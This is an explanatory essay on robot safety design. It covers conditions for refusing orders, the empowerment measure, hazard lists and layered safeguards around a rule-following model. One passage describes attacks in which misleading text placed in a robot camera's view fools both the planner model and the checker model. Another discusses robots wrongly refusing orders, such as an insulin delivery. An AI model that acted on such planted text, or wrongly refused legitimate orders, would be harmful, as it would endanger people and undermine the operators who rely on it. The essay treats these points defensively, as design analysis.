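A robot that checks orders against rules will sometimes disobey. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, then at Tufts University, argued in *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"* (2015) that robots need to be able to do this, because people give orders that are mistaken, impossible or malicious. They proposed that a robot should accept an order only if it can answer yes to five questions:

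1. Does it know how to do the task?
2. Is it physically able to?
3. Can it do the task now, given its other goals?
4. Does the speaker's role oblige it to obey?
5. Is the action permissible?

If a condition fails, the robot explains which one, and the person can respond. In one demonstration, a small humanoid standing on a table refused to walk forward because there was nothing beyond the edge to support it. It walked forward after the person promised to catch it.

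The first four questions are ordinary engineering. The delivery robot already applies the fourth when it rejects the visitor's request to wait by the window. Only the fifth needs a judgement about harm, and a constitution is one way to supply it. Some of Sermanet and colleagues' generated rules do this, including one against following harmful orders from an authority figure. None of the five questions requires functional morality, the assumption that the robot itself makes moral decisions, because the maker can decide in advance which kinds of order the robot will refuse.

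The table demonstration also shows a weakness, because the robot has to rely on the promise and someone who wanted to break the robot could lie. For the same reason, the cleaning robot shouldn't pour the descaler into the bucket just because a visitor says it contains only water.

Refusing to start a task is usually safe, but refusing to stop is not, so designers should exempt stop commands from the check altogether. They also have to plan for harmful refusals. If the delivery robot wrongly decides that an insulin order is dangerous, a nurse must be able to open the drawer and take the insulin herself.

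### Preserving people's options

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani wanted to avoid rules in words altogether. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), they proposed that a robot should try to preserve people's capacity to act, and its own. They measured this capacity with a quantity from information theory:

E = max I(A; S)

A is what someone can do, S is what they will later perceive, and I is the amount of information A carries about S. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. When each action always has the same result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about.

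Suppose a patient in a wheelchair can reach eight places from a junction in the corridor. Her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the delivery robot blocks the way to four of them when it parks, her empowerment falls to 2 bits. A robot that tries to preserve her empowerment will park somewhere else, even if nobody has written a rule about wheelchairs. Injury also lowers a patient's empowerment because it reduces the number of places she can reach, and death reduces that number to zero.

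Salge and Polani linked three quantities to Asimov's three laws. The person's empowerment, or ability to influence the world, corresponds to the First Law, and the robot's own empowerment corresponds to the Third. They replaced the Second Law's obedience with the person's ability to influence the world through the robot, which is highest when the robot responds reliably.

Empowerment is attractive because the robot needs no definition of "harm" or list of hazards. But the formula counts a person's options regardless of whether they are good. For example, locking a medicine cupboard to protect a confused patient reduces the patient's empowerment, while a painful burn that heals may hardly change it. The robot would also need an accurate model of what each person can do and what would follow, which is easy to write down for a junction with eight exits but very hard for a busy ward. Salge and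 Polani offered empowerment as a heuristic, and it seems most useful for choosing between actions that the robot's hard limits already allow.

### Hazards that nobody can list

The strongest case for written rules is that the engineering procedure starts with a list of hazards, and some makers can't write a complete one. A maker of hospital delivery robots can walk through the building and write down most of what could go wrong, but a maker of general-purpose household robots doesn't know which homes its robots will enter or what their owners will ask for. If a home contains 200 objects and substances, there are 19,900 possible pairs and over 1.3 million groups of three. Most combinations are harmless, but the designers can't examine them all to find the few dangerous ones, such as bleach and descaler. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) calls the common-sense constraints of such places "innumerable".

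If a model is trained on a large part of what people have written, its training data probably includes warnings about bleach, blenders and nut allergies. The model can apply those warnings in a kitchen that its makers never saw, which a speed limit cannot do.

Makers can reply that they don't have to sell a robot for every task and place. They can restrict it to jobs they have analysed. AutoRT's rules excluded tasks involving people, sharp objects and electrical equipment, and Google's model card excludes safety-critical work. The delivery robot carries a locked drawer along mapped corridors and can't mix chemicals because it has no arm.

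Designers also don't need a separate entry for every object. ISO 12100's method works with kinds of hazard, such as heat, stored energy and harmful substances, and one measure can deal with a whole kind. If the hand is built so that it can't get hotter than 40 °C or push harder than a certain force, those limits apply whatever the robot is trying to do.

The reply works well for most robots at work today, because they have one job. It works less well for a household humanoid, which people would buy for its versatility. A written restriction is also weaker than a physical one, because an owner may ignore the terms of use but can't make a robot use an arm it doesn't have. And a maker that advertises a robot as able to do anything in the house can hardly claim afterwards that it didn't expect the robot to clean the bathroom.

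The argument shows that a list of engineered limits will be incomplete for a general-purpose robot, but not that a constitution will fill the gaps. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that no constitution covers every case and that the model has to interpret the rules with common sense. The maker then depends on the model's common sense, which it has no way to certify.

### A rule-following model inside hard limits

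Several developers therefore combine written rules with engineered limits. According to The Robot Report, Gemini Robotics 1.5 reasons about safety before it acts, and it also triggers separate low-level systems on the robot, such as collision avoidance. Sermanet and colleagues outlined but didn't build a physically separate "safety brain" that would check every command from the main model before it reached the motors.

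In such a design, the model proposes an action, a checker compares it with the constitution, and simple verified hardware and software enforce the limits on speed, force and distance regardless of the model's or checker's output. This outer layer does the same job as the simplex monitor or the control barrier function, so it can have a certified performance level with any model inside it.

The design is sound only if the model can't loosen the hard limits. It may slow or stop the robot earlier than those limits require, since the worst result is a delay. It shouldn't be able to raise the speed limit or cancel a protective stop. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes how the new model brings the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close, which is a useful additional layer. Hansen and Xu add that the robot resumes work by itself once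 the area is clear. Restarting is riskier than stopping, so a certified scanner has to keep the motors off until it also detects that the area is empty.

Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together prevent accidents. This works as long as the safeguards fail in different situations, but two different models may miss the same danger if they are given the same image. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes attacks in which someone places misleading text where a robot's camera will see it. A false label on a bottle could cause both the model that plans the task and the one that checks it to misidentify the contents.

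The limits on speed and force don't apply to the chlorine gas, so there is no outer layer of protection against it. Suppose the cleaning robot does ten jobs a day and its planner proposes a dangerous mixture once in 1,000 jobs (invented figures), or 3.65 times a year. A checker that independently missed one in ten of these proposals would let one through about every three years. If the checker misread the same labels as the planner, it could let through nearly all of them.

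The maker can control this hazard better with hardware. If the robot can dispense cleaning fluid only from a single sealed cartridge, and its hand can't open bottles, it can't mix two products, whatever the porter tells it or either model outputs. The constitution then has to cover only the hazards that nobody has found a way to control with hardware. Each time the checker blocks a dangerous action, the designers have another hazard to consider controlling this way.
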